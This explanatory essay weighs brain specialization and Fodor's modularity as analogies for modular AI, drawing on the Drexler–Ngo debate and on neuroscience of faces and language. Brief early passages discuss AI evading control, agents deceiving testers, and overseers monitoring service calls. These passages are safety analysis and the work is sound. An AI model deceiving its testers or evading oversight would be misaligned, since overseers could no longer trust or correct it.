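# Brain specialization and the modularity of mind as an analogy for modular AI

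## The question and the terms needed to ask it

The human brain has specialized parts. Some contribute more to vision than to other work, some to speech, and some to the control of movement. Yet a person usually acts as one agent with fairly coherent goals. Artificial neural networks, the technology behind current AI, can also have specialized parts, and people who worry about AI safety have asked what they can learn about these networks from the brain.

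In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo compared modular AI to the lobes of the human brain. He was replying to the engineer Eric Drexler, who had proposed that advanced AI could take the form of many bounded services. Ngo wrote that the proposal works only if each service performs a specific task that people know about. If "useful computation in general" were enough, each lobe would count as a service, and the lobes together would still be unsafe in all the standard ways. Safety researchers associate these standard dangers with a single powerful agent that pursues goals its makers did not intend, and that gathers resources or evades control because doing so helps with almost any goal.

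Ngo's remark concerns a definition and proves nothing about brains or networks, but it highlights that a system can have specialized parts without having parts that anyone could remove, test or isolate. It is not obvious how far specialization makes these things possible.

A *module* is a part of a system that is distinct in some respect, and much of the confusion in this subject comes from not saying which respect. A part shows *functional specialization* if it contributes more to one kind of task than to others. *Separability* is the degree to which someone can remove the part, run it alone, test it alone, replace it or withhold information from it. A spark plug is both specialized and separable, while the salt in a finished soup is specialized but can't be taken back out. The philosopher Jerry Fodor attached further conditions to the word "module", chiefly that a part can use only its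 inputs and its own store of information while it works. A *unified agent* is a system whose parts jointly select actions in pursuit of a fairly coherent set of goals.

### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. In translation, one of Drexler's main examples, the system receives text, returns the translated text, and the task ends. A very good translation system might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and geophysics, but Drexler saw no reason why that knowledge should lead the system to make plans about the world. Developers who optimize the system for quality and efficiency push it to spend all its computation on translating.

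Each such service is narrow. Drexler called the model comprehensive AI services (CAIS), and "comprehensive" refers to the whole collection. The collection includes the service of developing new services, so when no existing system covers a task, it can produce one that does. Drexler concluded that the collection would amount to general intelligence even though no single service would need to pursue general goals. He contrasted this with the picture then common in AI safety of one self-improving, superintelligent agent. In *Import AI 441*, Jack Clark (2026) credits him with seeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first encounter truly powerful AI as a set of interacting services.

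Drexler expected substantially distinct systems to handle translation, theorem proving, aircraft design and military strategy, each using narrower systems. For instance, a self-driving car that talks to its passengers would have separate components for vision, planning, recognizing speech and interpreting what the passengers mean.

Drexler hoped to achieve safety largely through the boundaries between components. He assumed that the inside of a trained network may stay incomprehensible, but people can still control what goes in and out. A component cannot use or pass on information it never received, however it encodes its messages. It can infer some of what it was not given, but inference has limits. For example, nobody could work out a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language. Developers can also test a component on its own in many settings before connecting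 it to anything. The same ability is harder to test inside an agent, because an agent with its own goals may have an incentive to deceive its testers.

Boundaries between services also let an overseer monitor which services a system uses. Drexler imagined a system that organizes food production. It would normally call on services for preparing and delivering food, but the overseer should raise an alarm if it calls on services for synthesizing neurotoxins and putting them in food. The overseer can do this without understanding how any of the services work. Separate systems can also criticize and attack one another's proposals, though this is of little use if they are all copies of one mind with the same aim.

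Drexler acknowledged that no bright line divides safe services from unsafe agents, that services coupled together might develop agent-like behavior nobody intended, and that people could use the services to build a dangerous agent on purpose. Ngo's main objection was that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Ngo worried especially about the component that combines the services. To allocate them across new and complex tasks, it would need a broad understanding of the world and long-term plans, which bounded services were supposed to do without.

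### Composing parts and partitioning wholes

All these protections require that the boundaries exist and that people know where they are. In section 15.5 of his report, Drexler argued that this structure arises when developers compose functional components, not when they partition a unitary system. The car's vision component, for example, had a known job before the car existed. Someone who starts from the idea of a single, universally competent machine will see modularity as the problem of cutting that machine into pieces. Drexler thought this starting point easily leads to confusion about how developers build such systems.

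Nobody built and tested the brain's visual areas before wiring them to the rest. Neuroscientists drew the boundaries between areas on a brain that already worked as a whole. By Drexler's account, then, the brain is a poor model for a system of services, and he said that evolved and engineered intelligence differ profoundly. An organism needs general life skills, continuous existence and the capacity to act in the world on its own behalf, all of which are optional for an engineered system. Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* adds that evolution kept only creatures that preserved themselves, whereas developers optimize models for performing tasks. Ngo leaned the other way, because humans are the only known example of general intelligence. If progress in AI comes mostly from semi-random search with a lot of computing power, as evolution's did, he thought the result may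 well resemble what evolution produced.

Large trained networks fall between the car and the brain. People design them, but often produce them by *end-to-end training*, which adjusts all the parts together to improve the final result, without anyone specifying what each part should do. In section 17.3, Drexler asked whether this method would scale to systems with extremely broad capabilities. He conceded that if it did, at reasonable cost and with good results, advanced AI might lack the points of control that engineers rely on, because the functions of its components might not be "identifiable, separable, and subject to intensive training and testing."

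He then argued that this was unlikely. Witty conversation and skillful driving are different tasks with different measures of success, and he found it implausible that training one undifferentiated system would be the best way to get both. Components with broader training should also be more robust. A system that learns only from roads will rarely encounter a child chasing a ball, while a general model of human behavior could have learned about that from playgrounds. Ngo replied that end-to-end training was already beating other approaches on fairly simple tasks, because people are not clever enough to understand how the best internal structures work. Ngo accepted that a general AI might be modular, but objected to requiring that humans specify the modules or even understand them, and he mentioned the lobes of the brain in making this objection.

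Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher who debated the proposal with Drexler, divided the disagreement into two questions. The first is whether advanced systems will be modular, structured and transparent, or opaque and well integrated. The second is whether an opaque, well-integrated system would also pursue long-term goals in the way that makes a powerful agent dangerous. Shah expected modular systems to come first and integrated ones to replace them gradually, task by task, as computing power and data grew, as had already happened in computer vision and language processing. He granted that a structured system would cope better with unfamiliar situations. But he thought integration would erode the safety benefits, because it is harder to say what information a given service lacks once services share their internal representations. He was much less sure about the second question, since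 an integrated system might still work on bounded tasks and never search for long-term plans. He also accepted that real systems would fall on a spectrum between modular and integrated.

Leading general models now work as agents, carrying out long series of steps toward a goal. In Anthropic's 2026 customer story *Working at the frontier*, for example, a manager at the Japanese company Rakuten describes giving more and more work to agents that run on Claude models.

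### How researchers study the parts of a brain

The *cortex* is the folded outer sheet of the brain. It is a few millimeters thick and handles much of the processing for perception, language, planning and voluntary movement. Its nerve cells, or neurons, pass electrical and chemical signals to one another and to deeper structures. Anatomists divide each half of the cortex into four main lobes, named after the skull bones that cover them. A lobe is therefore a very coarse unit, containing many smaller regions with different specializations. Ngo's choice of the lobe suits his purpose because nobody could write down a single task that covers everything a lobe does.

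*Brain imaging* shows activity in a living brain. The most common method in research on specialization, functional magnetic resonance imaging, tracks blood oxygen, which rises in a patch of cortex a few seconds after the neurons there become more active. Researchers scan volunteers during two different tasks and compare the scans to find where activity goes up. This comparison cannot by itself establish whether a person needs that region to do the task.

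A *lesion* is an area of damage left by a stroke, an injury or surgery. Lesion studies compare what patients can no longer do with where the damage lies. Some patients, for example, can no longer recognize faces but can still read. Neuropsychologists call this a *dissociation*, meaning that one ability is impaired while another is spared. The method is limited in humans because strokes do not follow the borders that scientists want to test, and they often destroy several regions along with the fibers that connect others.

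### How a network gets its parts

An *artificial neuron* is a small piece of arithmetic. It takes numbers x₁ to xₙ as inputs, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results with a constant b, and puts the sum through a simple function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The name comes from the brain, but the resemblance is loose. A network connects many such units, usually in layers, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Large models have billions of weights or more.

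*Training* sets the weights, which start out more or less random. The network processes an example, a program measures how far the output falls from the desired one, and an algorithm works out how a slight change in each weight would affect the error. The algorithm then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and the process repeats for an enormous number of examples. Nobody needs to specify what a particular neuron should represent. Any specialization inside the network appears because it lowered the error. Researchers can look for it afterwards using *ablation*, a rough equivalent of a lesion, in which they switch off or overwrite part of the network and see what fails.

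Some networks have visible internal divisions from the start. In a *mixture-of-experts model*, certain layers contain many parallel subnetworks, called *experts*. A learned component, the *router*, scores the experts for each piece of input and sends that piece to only a few of them. The layer then adds up the chosen experts' outputs, usually in proportion to their scores. This design lets the model hold far more weights than it has to use on any one word. Drexler described a 2017 translation system of this kind, in which the router picked several experts from a pool of thousands and the design raised the model's capacity about a thousandfold. The experts began as undifferentiated networks and came to specialize in peculiar aspects of grammar and meaning during training.

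Drexler took this as a sign that even tasks that look indivisible end up with a division of labor. That may be true, but the example fits badly with his section 15.5, because nobody composed the system from components with known jobs. Engineers built the slots for the experts, which developed their specialties during training. An expert whose specialty people discover only afterwards, if at all, does not meet Ngo's condition for a service. Experiments on trained models are needed to determine whether such an expert is separable in practice.

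### Two arguments from the brain

People draw opposite morals from the brain. The cautious argument runs as follows.

1. The human brain has functionally specialized parts.
2. A person with such a brain usually acts as a unified agent.
3. So specialization among the parts of a system does not prevent the whole from being a unified agent.
4. Some neural networks also have functionally specialized parts.
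5. So a network with specialized parts may be a unified agent too, and the specialization alone is no reason to think otherwise.

The hopeful argument starts from the same fact and takes its next step from the patients with lesions.

1. The human brain has functionally specialized parts.
2. Damage to some of those parts removes one function and leaves most others in place.
3. So in at least one highly capable system, specialization allows functions to be lost singly.
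4. Some neural networks also have functionally specialized parts.
5. So developers may be able to find the part of a network that serves a given function, isolate it, and remove it while the rest keeps working.

The two conclusions are compatible. A person who loses only the ability to recognize faces after a stroke still makes plans and acts on them as one agent. Likewise, a developer might remove a dangerous skill from a network and still be left with a unified agent.

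## What it means for a brain region to be specialized

When neuroscientists call a brain region specialized for a task, they may mean any of four things. The region may be *selective*, responding more strongly to that task than to others. It may have a definite *location* that researchers can draw a border around. It may be *necessary*, so that performance on the task falls when the region stops working. Or it may be *sufficient*, able to do the task with the rest of the brain removed.

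A part can have some of these properties without the others. A car's oil warning light responds to only one thing and is easy to locate, but the engine runs just as well without it. The battery is necessary for the radio but isn't selective for it, since it also powers the headlights.

Imaging provides evidence about a region's selectivity and location, while lesions and *electrical stimulation* provide evidence about whether the region is necessary. Stimulation can target tissue more precisely. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes on the brain's surface in people with severe epilepsy to find where the seizures start. While the patient is awake, doctors can record from a patch of cortex a few millimeters wide and then pass a weak current through it. If the patient's perception changes, the tissue that the current reached plays some causal role. Stimulation supports necessity less directly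 than a lesion does, though, because it shows a brief change in perception rather than the loss of an ability.

None of these methods shows that a region is sufficient for its function. To test that, a surgeon would have to remove the rest of the brain and keep the region working. A face region cut off from the eyes and the earlier visual areas would have nothing to analyze, and the person would have no way to report the result. Lesions test the opposite, which is what the rest of the brain can do without the region. Stimulating a region can evoke an experience, but only while other regions are working and can respond to the signal. Drexler's developers could run a translation service by itself before connecting it to anything, but nobody has done the equivalent with a piece of human cortex.

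### The fusiform face area

The best-studied specialized region is on the *fusiform gyrus*, a long fold on the underside of the brain. Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997), in *The fusiform face area*, scanned 15 people as they looked at faces and at common objects. In 12 of them, a patch of this fold was significantly more active for faces than for objects.

That comparison alone leaves many other explanations open. For example, faces might simply attract more attention than objects, or the patch might respond to anything alive. The researchers therefore located the patch in each person and ran further tests with groups of five people. The patch responded more to intact two-tone faces than to scrambled ones, more to faces than to houses, and more to faces with the hair hidden than to hands. It still responded more to faces than to hands when people had to compare each picture with the one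 before, which required attention to both. The paper's subtitle calls the region a "module", but its evidence concerns only the region's selectivity and location.

Later researchers used electrodes to look for a causal role. Rangarajan, Hermes and colleagues, in *Electrical Stimulation of the Left and Right Human Fusiform Gyrus* (2014), studied ten epilepsy patients, five with electrodes on the right side and five on the left. Recordings showed 13 face-selective sites on the right and 12 on the left. When doctors stimulated the right fusiform gyrus, all five patients saw faces change, and one told the doctor, "You just turned into somebody else." When they stimulated the left, four patients saw sparkles, lights or colored balls and the fifth noticed nothing. None of these five saw a face change, even though some of the stimulated tissue was strongly face-selective. The left side may contribute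 to face perception in a way that a patient would not notice at the bedside, but a strong response to faces clearly did not reliably predict the effect of stimulation.

*Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* (Schrouff, Raccah and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar gap within the face-selective tissue. The researchers recorded from 357 sites in eight patients, and 48 responded more to human faces than to anything else. Doctors then stimulated 52 sites in the fusiform gyrus. Patients saw faces distort when the current was applied to 6 of the 24 face-selective sites and 3 of the 28 others. All nine of these sites lay toward the back of the gyrus, and the three non-selective ones bordered selective sites that the current had probably reached. Still, three quarters of the selective sites produced no distortion. A weak current or compensation by neighboring tissue could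 explain some of these cases.

The most specific effect comes from a single patient, whose face area Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues (2017) stimulated in *Facephenes and rainbows* while he looked at various objects. He reported seeing an illusory face on top of whatever he was viewing. Stimulation of nearby color-preferring sites produced rainbows. The objects themselves looked unchanged. Recordings from the face area also contain information about things other than faces, which many researchers had taken as a sign that the area helps to perceive those things too. If it did, stimulating it should have altered how the objects looked. The result rests on one man's descriptions, and it does not show that the face area is sufficient on its own for perceiving a face, because the rest of his visual system was working normally.

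Unlike stimulation, lesions can cause a lasting loss of function. Damage to this part of the brain on both sides, or on the right alone, can leave a person with impaired face perception. But lesions give imprecise evidence about location, as Rangarajan and colleagues point out, so the case that the right fusiform gyrus is necessary for normal face perception depends on combining evidence from lesions and stimulation.

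### Mapping one person at a time

Kanwisher marked the region first, using what researchers now call a *functional localizer*. This is a short pair of tasks, such as viewing faces and objects or reading sentences and strings of made-up words, that locates a region in an individual's brain. Researchers then use separate data to test what else the region responds to. A scan divides the brain into many thousands of tiny blocks, or *voxels*, and searching all of them will turn up some apparent effects by chance. Testing one region chosen in advance largely avoids this problem.

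Localizers also account for differences between brains. The folds of the cortex do not reliably predict its functional borders. Suppose a spot belongs to the language network in one person and to a neighboring network in another. A group average will show a spot that responds moderately to both kinds of task, although neither person has such tissue. According to *The Domain-General Multiple Demand Network Is More Active in Early Balanced Bilinguals*, an imaging study that used localizers, larger samples do not remove this error, because it comes from lining up brains that differ.

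Du, DiNicola and colleagues (2024), in *Organization of the human cerebral cortex estimated within individuals*, mapped whole networks in each person. They first refined the method on two women, each scanned 31 times. While the women rested, activity in some distant areas rose and fell together, and a program grouped those areas into 15 networks. When the researchers divided each woman's scans into three batches, an average of 83 percent of points on the cortex fell in the same network each time for one woman, and 87 percent for the other. The two women's maps agreed at only about 55 percent of points. Most of that disagreement must reflect real differences between the women, which averaging their scans would have blurred.

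The researchers then scanned 15 new people 8 to 11 times each while giving them tasks. One of the networks responded most to reading sentences, another to recalling or imagining events, and a third to *theory of mind*, which means working out what other people think and feel. In the 13 people with usable data for all three tasks, each task activated its own network significantly more than either of the other two. The three networks sit side by side in several parts of the cortex, and older group maps had merged much of their area into a single "default network".

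The researchers chose the number 15, so it is not a finding. The agreement with the tasks is better evidence, because the program drew the borders from resting scans alone and those borders then predicted where the task responses would fall. The match was imperfect, since some frontal responses in one participant fell outside the predicted borders and one of the 15 networks did not respond clearly to any task. For theory of mind, the results show where the network is and that it responds selectively, but they leave open whether a person needs it to understand others.

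### Thinking without the language network

For language, there is also evidence about whether a brain network is necessary. In *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape*, Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024) reviewed research on a core network in the left frontal and temporal lobes. They describe its parts as strongly interconnected and selective for language, whether the words are heard or seen. Damage to it can cause *aphasia*, a partial or severe loss of language. Researchers can study people with severe aphasia to find out whether the network is also needed for thinking.

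*The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* (2021) used brain imaging to show that the language network was active in healthy volunteers while they judged events shown in pictures, with no words involved. The researchers also tested two people, S.A. and P.R., whose strokes had extensively damaged the network. Neither could name any pictures aloud, and P.R. could name only 2 out of 60 in writing, but both could still make sense of pictured events. This suggests that people can do the task without most of the language network, even though it is active when healthy people do it.

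*Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* (2015), a study of people with aphasia and people with delayed language, disputes the usual reading of such cases. It argues that the patients who reason well have mostly lost grammar, but still understand single words and may have kept some inner speech. It also argues that patients who fail even at matching a word to a picture are a better test, and that they reason badly. The objection fits S.A. and P.R., who both did well at matching words to pictures.

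Poor reasoning in the most severe cases is hard to interpret too, because a stroke large enough to destroy core language may also damage nearby regions that reasoning depends on. Patients who keep their other abilities are more informative. *Different Cognitive Profiles of Patients with Severe Aphasia* describes an earlier study of 17 people with global aphasia, the most severe form. One group had almost normal attention, memory and nonverbal intelligence, another had selective deficits, and the rest had severe impairments throughout. Their scores on these tests did not depend on how much spoken language they could understand. If thinking in general required the language network, the nearly normal group would be hard to explain.

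### Double dissociation

These patients have lost language but kept other kinds of thinking, which is a dissociation in one direction. Neuropsychologists trust a *double dissociation* more, where other patients show the reverse pattern. A small invented example shows why.

Suppose that face recognition and reading both draw on one shared resource, and that a healthy brain has 100 units of it. Perfect face recognition takes 30 units and perfect reading takes 70. If either task gets fewer units than it needs, performance on that task falls in proportion.

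| Units left after damage | Face recognition | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 35 | 100% | 50% |
| 15 | 50% | 21% |

A patient with 35 units left recognizes faces perfectly but reads badly, because reading is the harder task. The stroke appears to have hit a reading region, though this brain has none. Damage to the resource could not produce the reverse pattern, because any loss that harms face recognition harms reading more. Now suppose a second patient scores 50 percent on faces and 100 percent on reading. Her face score implies that she has 15 units left, but her reading score implies at least 70, so the two tasks cannot depend on a single resource.

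It does not follow that the brain has one module for faces and another for reading. The psychologist David Plaut made this point in *Double Dissociation without Modularity* (1995), using an artificial network he had developed with Tim Shallice. The network read words by way of their meanings. One set of connections led from the letters to units that stood for features of meaning. Another linked those units to "clean-up" units, which pulled a rough pattern of meaning toward the exact pattern of a known word.

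Concrete words, such as names of objects, had roughly four times as many features as abstract words. These extra features gave the clean-up units more information to use, so the network came to rely heavily on those units for concrete words. When Plaut damaged the connections from the letters, the network produced only rough patterns of meaning. The clean-up units could often repair these patterns for concrete words, so abstract words suffered more. Severe damage to the clean-up connections impaired concrete words more. Real patients show both patterns. Every word used both sets of connections, although someone who saw only the test scores might conclude that the network kept concrete and abstract words in different places. The effects of lesions of the same kind and size also varied with which connections were lost, and Plaut warned against drawing conclusions from single patients.

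One reply is that Plaut's network did have parts with different jobs, so the double dissociation correctly showed that the two sets of connections contributed differently. The mistake would be labeling them "concrete" and "abstract". John Bullinaria and Nick Chater (1995) damaged networks without any such division and found that dissociations in both directions tended to disappear in larger networks. They suspected that small networks produce them by accident, because a few units matter so much. Max Coltheart and Martin Davies (2003) answered the general worry by saying that no data in any science compel anyone to accept a single theory. On their view, a double dissociation supports separate modules when modules explain it better than the available alternatives do.

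A narrower version of Plaut's warning still holds despite these replies. A double dissociation is good evidence that a system is not uniform, but it does not show what each part does or whether any part could do its job alone. The same is true of ablation in artificial networks, of which Plaut's experiment was an early example.

### The dispute over localization

Some neuroscientists think their field has put too much effort into matching functions to places. Noble, Curtiss and colleagues (2024), in *The tip of the iceberg*, argue that the standard methods exaggerate how local brain functions are. A typical analysis tests each voxel separately and keeps only those that pass a strict threshold. If a task changes activity faintly across most of the brain and strongly in a few spots, the published map will show only those spots. Other researchers then target the same spots in their own studies,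 which reinforces the picture. Noble and colleagues add that a region's behavior depends on the state of the network around it, and that different systems can support the same function. Stimulation studies can also make functions look more local than they are, because a current applied at one point may disturb the whole system.

The argument about thresholds gives readers good reason to distrust brain maps that show only a few active regions. But it concerns where activity occurs, and the experiment with S.A. and P.R. shows that a region can be active during a task even though people can do the task without that region. The faint activity below the threshold may be equally unnecessary. Schalk and colleagues make the same point about information, noting that researchers can often decode things from a region that the brain does not use to perceive them.

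The recordings by Schrouff and colleagues also support concentration over wide distribution, at least for faces. The team trained programs to tell from brain activity whether a patient was looking at a human face. This worked in all eight patients when the programs used every recording site in the temporal lobe, but in only two when the face-selective sites were left out. Leaving out the same number of sites at random, while keeping at least one face-selective site, made no significant difference overall. This evidence is not conclusive, because a few dozen electrodes per patient could miss a weak signal spread over the whole lobe.

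The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Noble and colleagues accept that localization has identified key regions for movement and language, and they expect specialized circuits mainly for basic and automatic processes such as early vision. Defenders of specialization rarely say that every ability has its own region. Kanwisher and Yovel (2006), in *The fusiform face area*, claimed only that "at least one complex cognitive function", face perception, has a cortical network that it shares with few other functions, if any. Even for faces, the borders of the category are uncertain. *The cortical canvas* (2026), which worked out what kind of image each voxel prefers, found that the preferred images in face areas are often blue, although faces are warmer in color than their backgrounds, so these areas may respond partly to people in their surroundings, including their clothes.

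The main disagreement is over higher functions. Language and theory of mind are neither basic nor automatic in the way early vision is, so their selective networks don't fit the expectation that specialization occurs mostly near the senses. Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025) wrote a letter objecting to the review by Fedorenko and colleagues and arguing that language is distributed widely through the brain. The two groups differ partly over what to count as language. Following a conversation takes hearing, memory, attention and knowledge of the speaker, which together involve much of the brain. Fedorenko and colleagues set those components aside and ask whether what remains has its own network.

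## Fodor's modules and the part of the mind he thought was not modular

Even if a brain region responds only to faces, and a person needs it to recognize anyone, it might still draw on everything that person knows. Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, made the question of what information a part of the mind can use while it works central to his account of modules. He was reviving the old idea that the mind has distinct faculties, and wanted to work out which of them are modules.

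Fodor defined modules loosely, by nine features that tend to occur together. He called a system modular if it had most of them "to some interesting extent", so modularity in his sense comes in degrees.

| What the mark concerns | Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Flow of information | Informational encapsulation | While it works, the system can use only its inputs and its own store of information |
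| | Limited central access | The person is aware of the result but not of the steps that led to it |
| Manner of working | Mandatory operation | The right input starts the system, and the person cannot choose to stop it |
| | Speed | It finishes within about half a second |
| | Shallow outputs | Its results are cheap to compute and not very specific: "dog" or "chair", but not "proton" |
| Subject matter | Domain specificity | It answers only a narrow range of questions |
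| Brain | Fixed neural architecture | It has its own dedicated circuitry |
| | Characteristic breakdowns | Damage can impair it in a specific way and spare other systems |
| Development | Characteristic pace and sequence | It develops in much the same order, at much the same ages, in everyone |

Understanding speech has most of these marks and is a recurring example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Modularity of Mind* (2009, revised 2025). A speaker of English cannot hear English as mere noise. She knows what a sentence means but cannot observe how she got from the sounds to the meaning. When people repeat speech aloud as they hear it, they typically lag a quarter of a second behind, or about one syllable. Children in all cultures say single words at about 12 months and use complex grammar at about 24. Brain damage can take away complex grammar while leaving a person otherwise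 normal.

### Why encapsulation came first

Fodor thought that encapsulation was perhaps the most important mark of modularity. It is easily confused with domain specificity, since both restrict information. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, domain specificity limits which inputs a system can process, while encapsulation limits what it can consult once it has started. For example, a tax adviser who answers only tax questions but can look up anything is domain-specific but not encapsulated, while a student who sits a closed-book exam on every school subject is encapsulated but not domain-specific.

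Fodor's example of a module was the system that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. It can use only the sounds that reach the ear and a stored grammar of the language, so it cannot draw on what the listener knows about the speaker or the weather.

Encapsulation would also explain several of the other marks. A system with little information to search can work fast. If it has no access to what the person wants, the person cannot switch it off at will. Its outputs will tend to be shallow, because more specific conclusions usually take more computation.

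The standard illustration is the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two lines have the same length, but one ends in ordinary arrowheads and the other in reversed arrowheads, whose fins spread out beyond the line. The second line looks longer, even to someone who has measured both and believes they are equal. On Fodor's account, the visual system works out the lengths without access to that belief. But the illusion shows only that this particular belief has no effect, and other beliefs might still affect vision.

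Susceptibility to the illusion also varies. Segall, Campbell and Herskovits reported in 1966 that Western adults were more susceptible than adults elsewhere, and that some hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari Desert were nearly immune. Within a culture, children were more susceptible than adults. Visual experience in childhood may therefore shape how the system works. This is a problem for the idea that vision is innate, but not for encapsulation, because a system can develop differently in different surroundings and still be unaffected by a person's current beliefs. Robert McCauley and Joseph Henrich, who used these findings against Fodor, conceded that they do not show current beliefs altering the illusion.

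### Sounds, flashes and missing letters

The philosopher Jesse Prinz argued in 2006 that perception and language are rarely modular in Fodor's sense, and above all that they are not encapsulated. Some of his evidence came from cases where one sense influences another. In the *McGurk effect*, for example, people who watch a video of a mouth saying "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba" hear "da".

A defender of Fodor can reply that speech perception is a single system that takes both sounds and lip movements as inputs. The system would then be encapsulated even though it uses two senses. This reply is plausible because lip movements carry information about speech, which is still the system's subject matter.

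The reply works less well for the *double-flash illusion*, in which people are shown one flash of light, hear two beeps, and report two flashes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no single domain-specific system could plausibly produce this effect. Counting all of perception as one large module would preserve encapsulation, but that module would cover a much wider subject matter and so lose domain specificity.

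The double-flash illusion does not show that beliefs affect vision. Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl (2016), in *Cognition does not affect perception*, point out that the beeps have their effect in under a tenth of a second, whatever the viewer wants. Visual processing may respond to sounds but not to what the person thinks.

Speech is a harder case. In *phoneme restoration*, an experimenter replaces one speech sound in a recorded sentence with a cough, and listeners report hearing the missing sound. A stored list of English words would be enough to supply the "s" in "legi*latures", where the asterisk marks the cough. Fodor can allow that, because the list could belong to the language system. But listeners also hear "wh" in "the *eel is on the axle" and "p" in "the *eel is on the orange". Both "wheel" and "peel" are English words, so a list would not be enough to choose between them. The listeners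 seem to use their knowledge that wheels go on axles and oranges have peel.

Listeners may hear an unclear sound and only afterwards judge which word it must have been. *Bottoms up!*, a commentary on Firestone and Scholl's paper, warns that research on speech perception often has the same problems as research on vision, and that one of the main problems is confusing perception with judgment.

### Whether beliefs change what people see

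Philosophers call perception *cognitively penetrable* if a person's beliefs, desires or intentions directly alter how it works, in a way that makes sense given their content. If the belief that bananas are yellow makes a gray picture of a banana look slightly yellow, that belief has penetrated vision. An encapsulated system cannot be penetrable, but an impenetrable system may still not be encapsulated if it uses information from another sense.

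Firestone and Scholl counted more than 175 papers published since 1995 that reported effects of this kind. According to these papers, desirable objects look closer, hills look steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks, and faces look lighter or darker depending on the race viewers assign to them. Firestone and Scholl argued that none of this work provides compelling evidence that thinking changes seeing.

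They first set aside cases in which a person merely changes the input. Someone who wants darkness can close her eyes, but her desire does not change how her visual system processes light. They then identified six recurring mistakes in the remaining studies, including failing to check whether an effect disappears when it should.

They illustrated this mistake with the painter El Greco, whose human figures are elongated. Some people once thought that he had an eye defect that stretched everything he saw. But such a defect would have stretched his view of the canvas as well, and the two distortions would have canceled out, so it can't explain the elongated figures.

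Firestone and Scholl applied the same reasoning to a study in which people rated a room as darker after thinking about something unethical they had done. The original participants gave numerical ratings, but Firestone and Scholl asked people to pick a matching patch from a row of grays. If guilt made the world look darker, the patches would look darker too, and people should choose the same patch they would have chosen otherwise. They still chose a darker one, so the effect, though real, cannot have been on how the room looked.

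They found the same thing with a report that doorway-like gaps look narrower to people holding a wide rod. The effect persisted when people answered by adjusting a second gap, even though that gap should have looked narrower too and cancelled the effect out. Other researchers had found that people who throw a heavy ball at a target overestimate its distance, but this effect vanished when a later team told participants to report only how far away the target looked. The extra effort had probably changed their judgment but not their vision.

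The history of an earlier finding also supported Firestone and Scholl's argument. In 1947 Jerome Bruner and Cecile Goodman reported that children saw coins as larger than cardboard discs of the same size. Later researchers could reproduce this only when people judged the sizes from memory.

These experiments refute particular studies more convincingly than the whole literature. The El Greco test works only where a distortion should affect the object and the measuring device equally, and extending the criticism to hundreds of other papers requires checking each one for a similar mistake. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science still lists the encapsulation of vision as disputed.

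The answer also depends on how much of perception is claimed to be encapsulated. *Revisiting the empirical case against perceptual modularity* (2015) discusses the modest thesis that perception has some component that receives input only from lower units in the perceptual hierarchy. That could be true even if beliefs affect later stages. Firestone and Scholl defended the bolder claim that beliefs do not affect what people see at all. Fodor needed a claim between these two, since he held that perception generally uses "considerably less than the organism may know". The evidence supports him, because illusions persist despite most of what people know about them, and a few genuine effects of belief would not change that.

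### The argument that central systems are not modular

Fodor thought that only *input systems*, which handle perception and language, are modular. They turn signals from the senses into a description of the world and pass it to the central systems, which form beliefs and make decisions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, vision describes the lines as unequal. The person still concludes that they are equal, because she also uses information that the lines' appearance could not give her, such as that rulers are reliable and that illusions exist.

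Fodor's argument that central systems are not modular depends on two properties of belief. The process of settling beliefs is *isotropic* if any belief may bear on any other. He wrote that in principle botany constrains astronomy, if only people could find the connection. The philosopher Peter Carruthers points to a link between solar physics and evolutionary theory. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the sun had probably shone for less than 100 million years. This counted against Darwin's theory, which seemed to require much longer, even though the calculation used no facts about animals.

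The process is *Quinean*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, if the support for a belief depends on the whole body of belief. In the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. They could give up the theory or suppose that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. Most preferred the second explanation because it left the rest of physics intact, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed, astronomers again looked for a planet, but there was none, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the discrepancy. To choose between a new planet and a new theory, they had to judge which would make their beliefs simpler and more plausible overall, and they couldn't judge that by looking at any single belief.

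With these terms, the argument runs as follows.

1. Central systems settle beliefs.
2. Settling beliefs is isotropic and Quinean.
3. No informationally encapsulated system can carry out an isotropic and Quinean process.
4. So no informationally encapsulated system can settle beliefs (from 2 and 3).
5. Every modular system is informationally encapsulated.
6. So no modular system can settle beliefs (from 4 and 5).
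7. So central systems are not modular (from 1 and 6).

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 2 is an obvious target, because Fodor supported it by comparing ordinary thinking to science. Scientists work in large communities and can take decades over a question, whereas a person deciding whether to cross the road has a second or two. The psychologist John Morton objected in *Too little and too latent* (1985) that Fodor believed in the integrity of his own belief system, but that Morton could not say the same of his own. People often hold two beliefs for years without noticing that they conflict.

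But failing to connect two beliefs is different from being unable to. When someone points out a conflict between them, a person can usually see it and may change her mind. The Müller-Lyer lines, however, still look unequal to her after she is reminded that a ruler shows they are the same length. Ordinary thinking may be much less thorough than science, but Fodor's argument requires only that it can draw on beliefs from almost anywhere.

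Premise 3 is harder to deny, because it follows almost directly from the definitions. A system that can consult any belief is not encapsulated, even if it consults only a few at a time. Avoiding this conclusion by counting every belief as an input to the system, or as part of its own store, would make every system encapsulated, and we could no longer use the term to tell systems apart.

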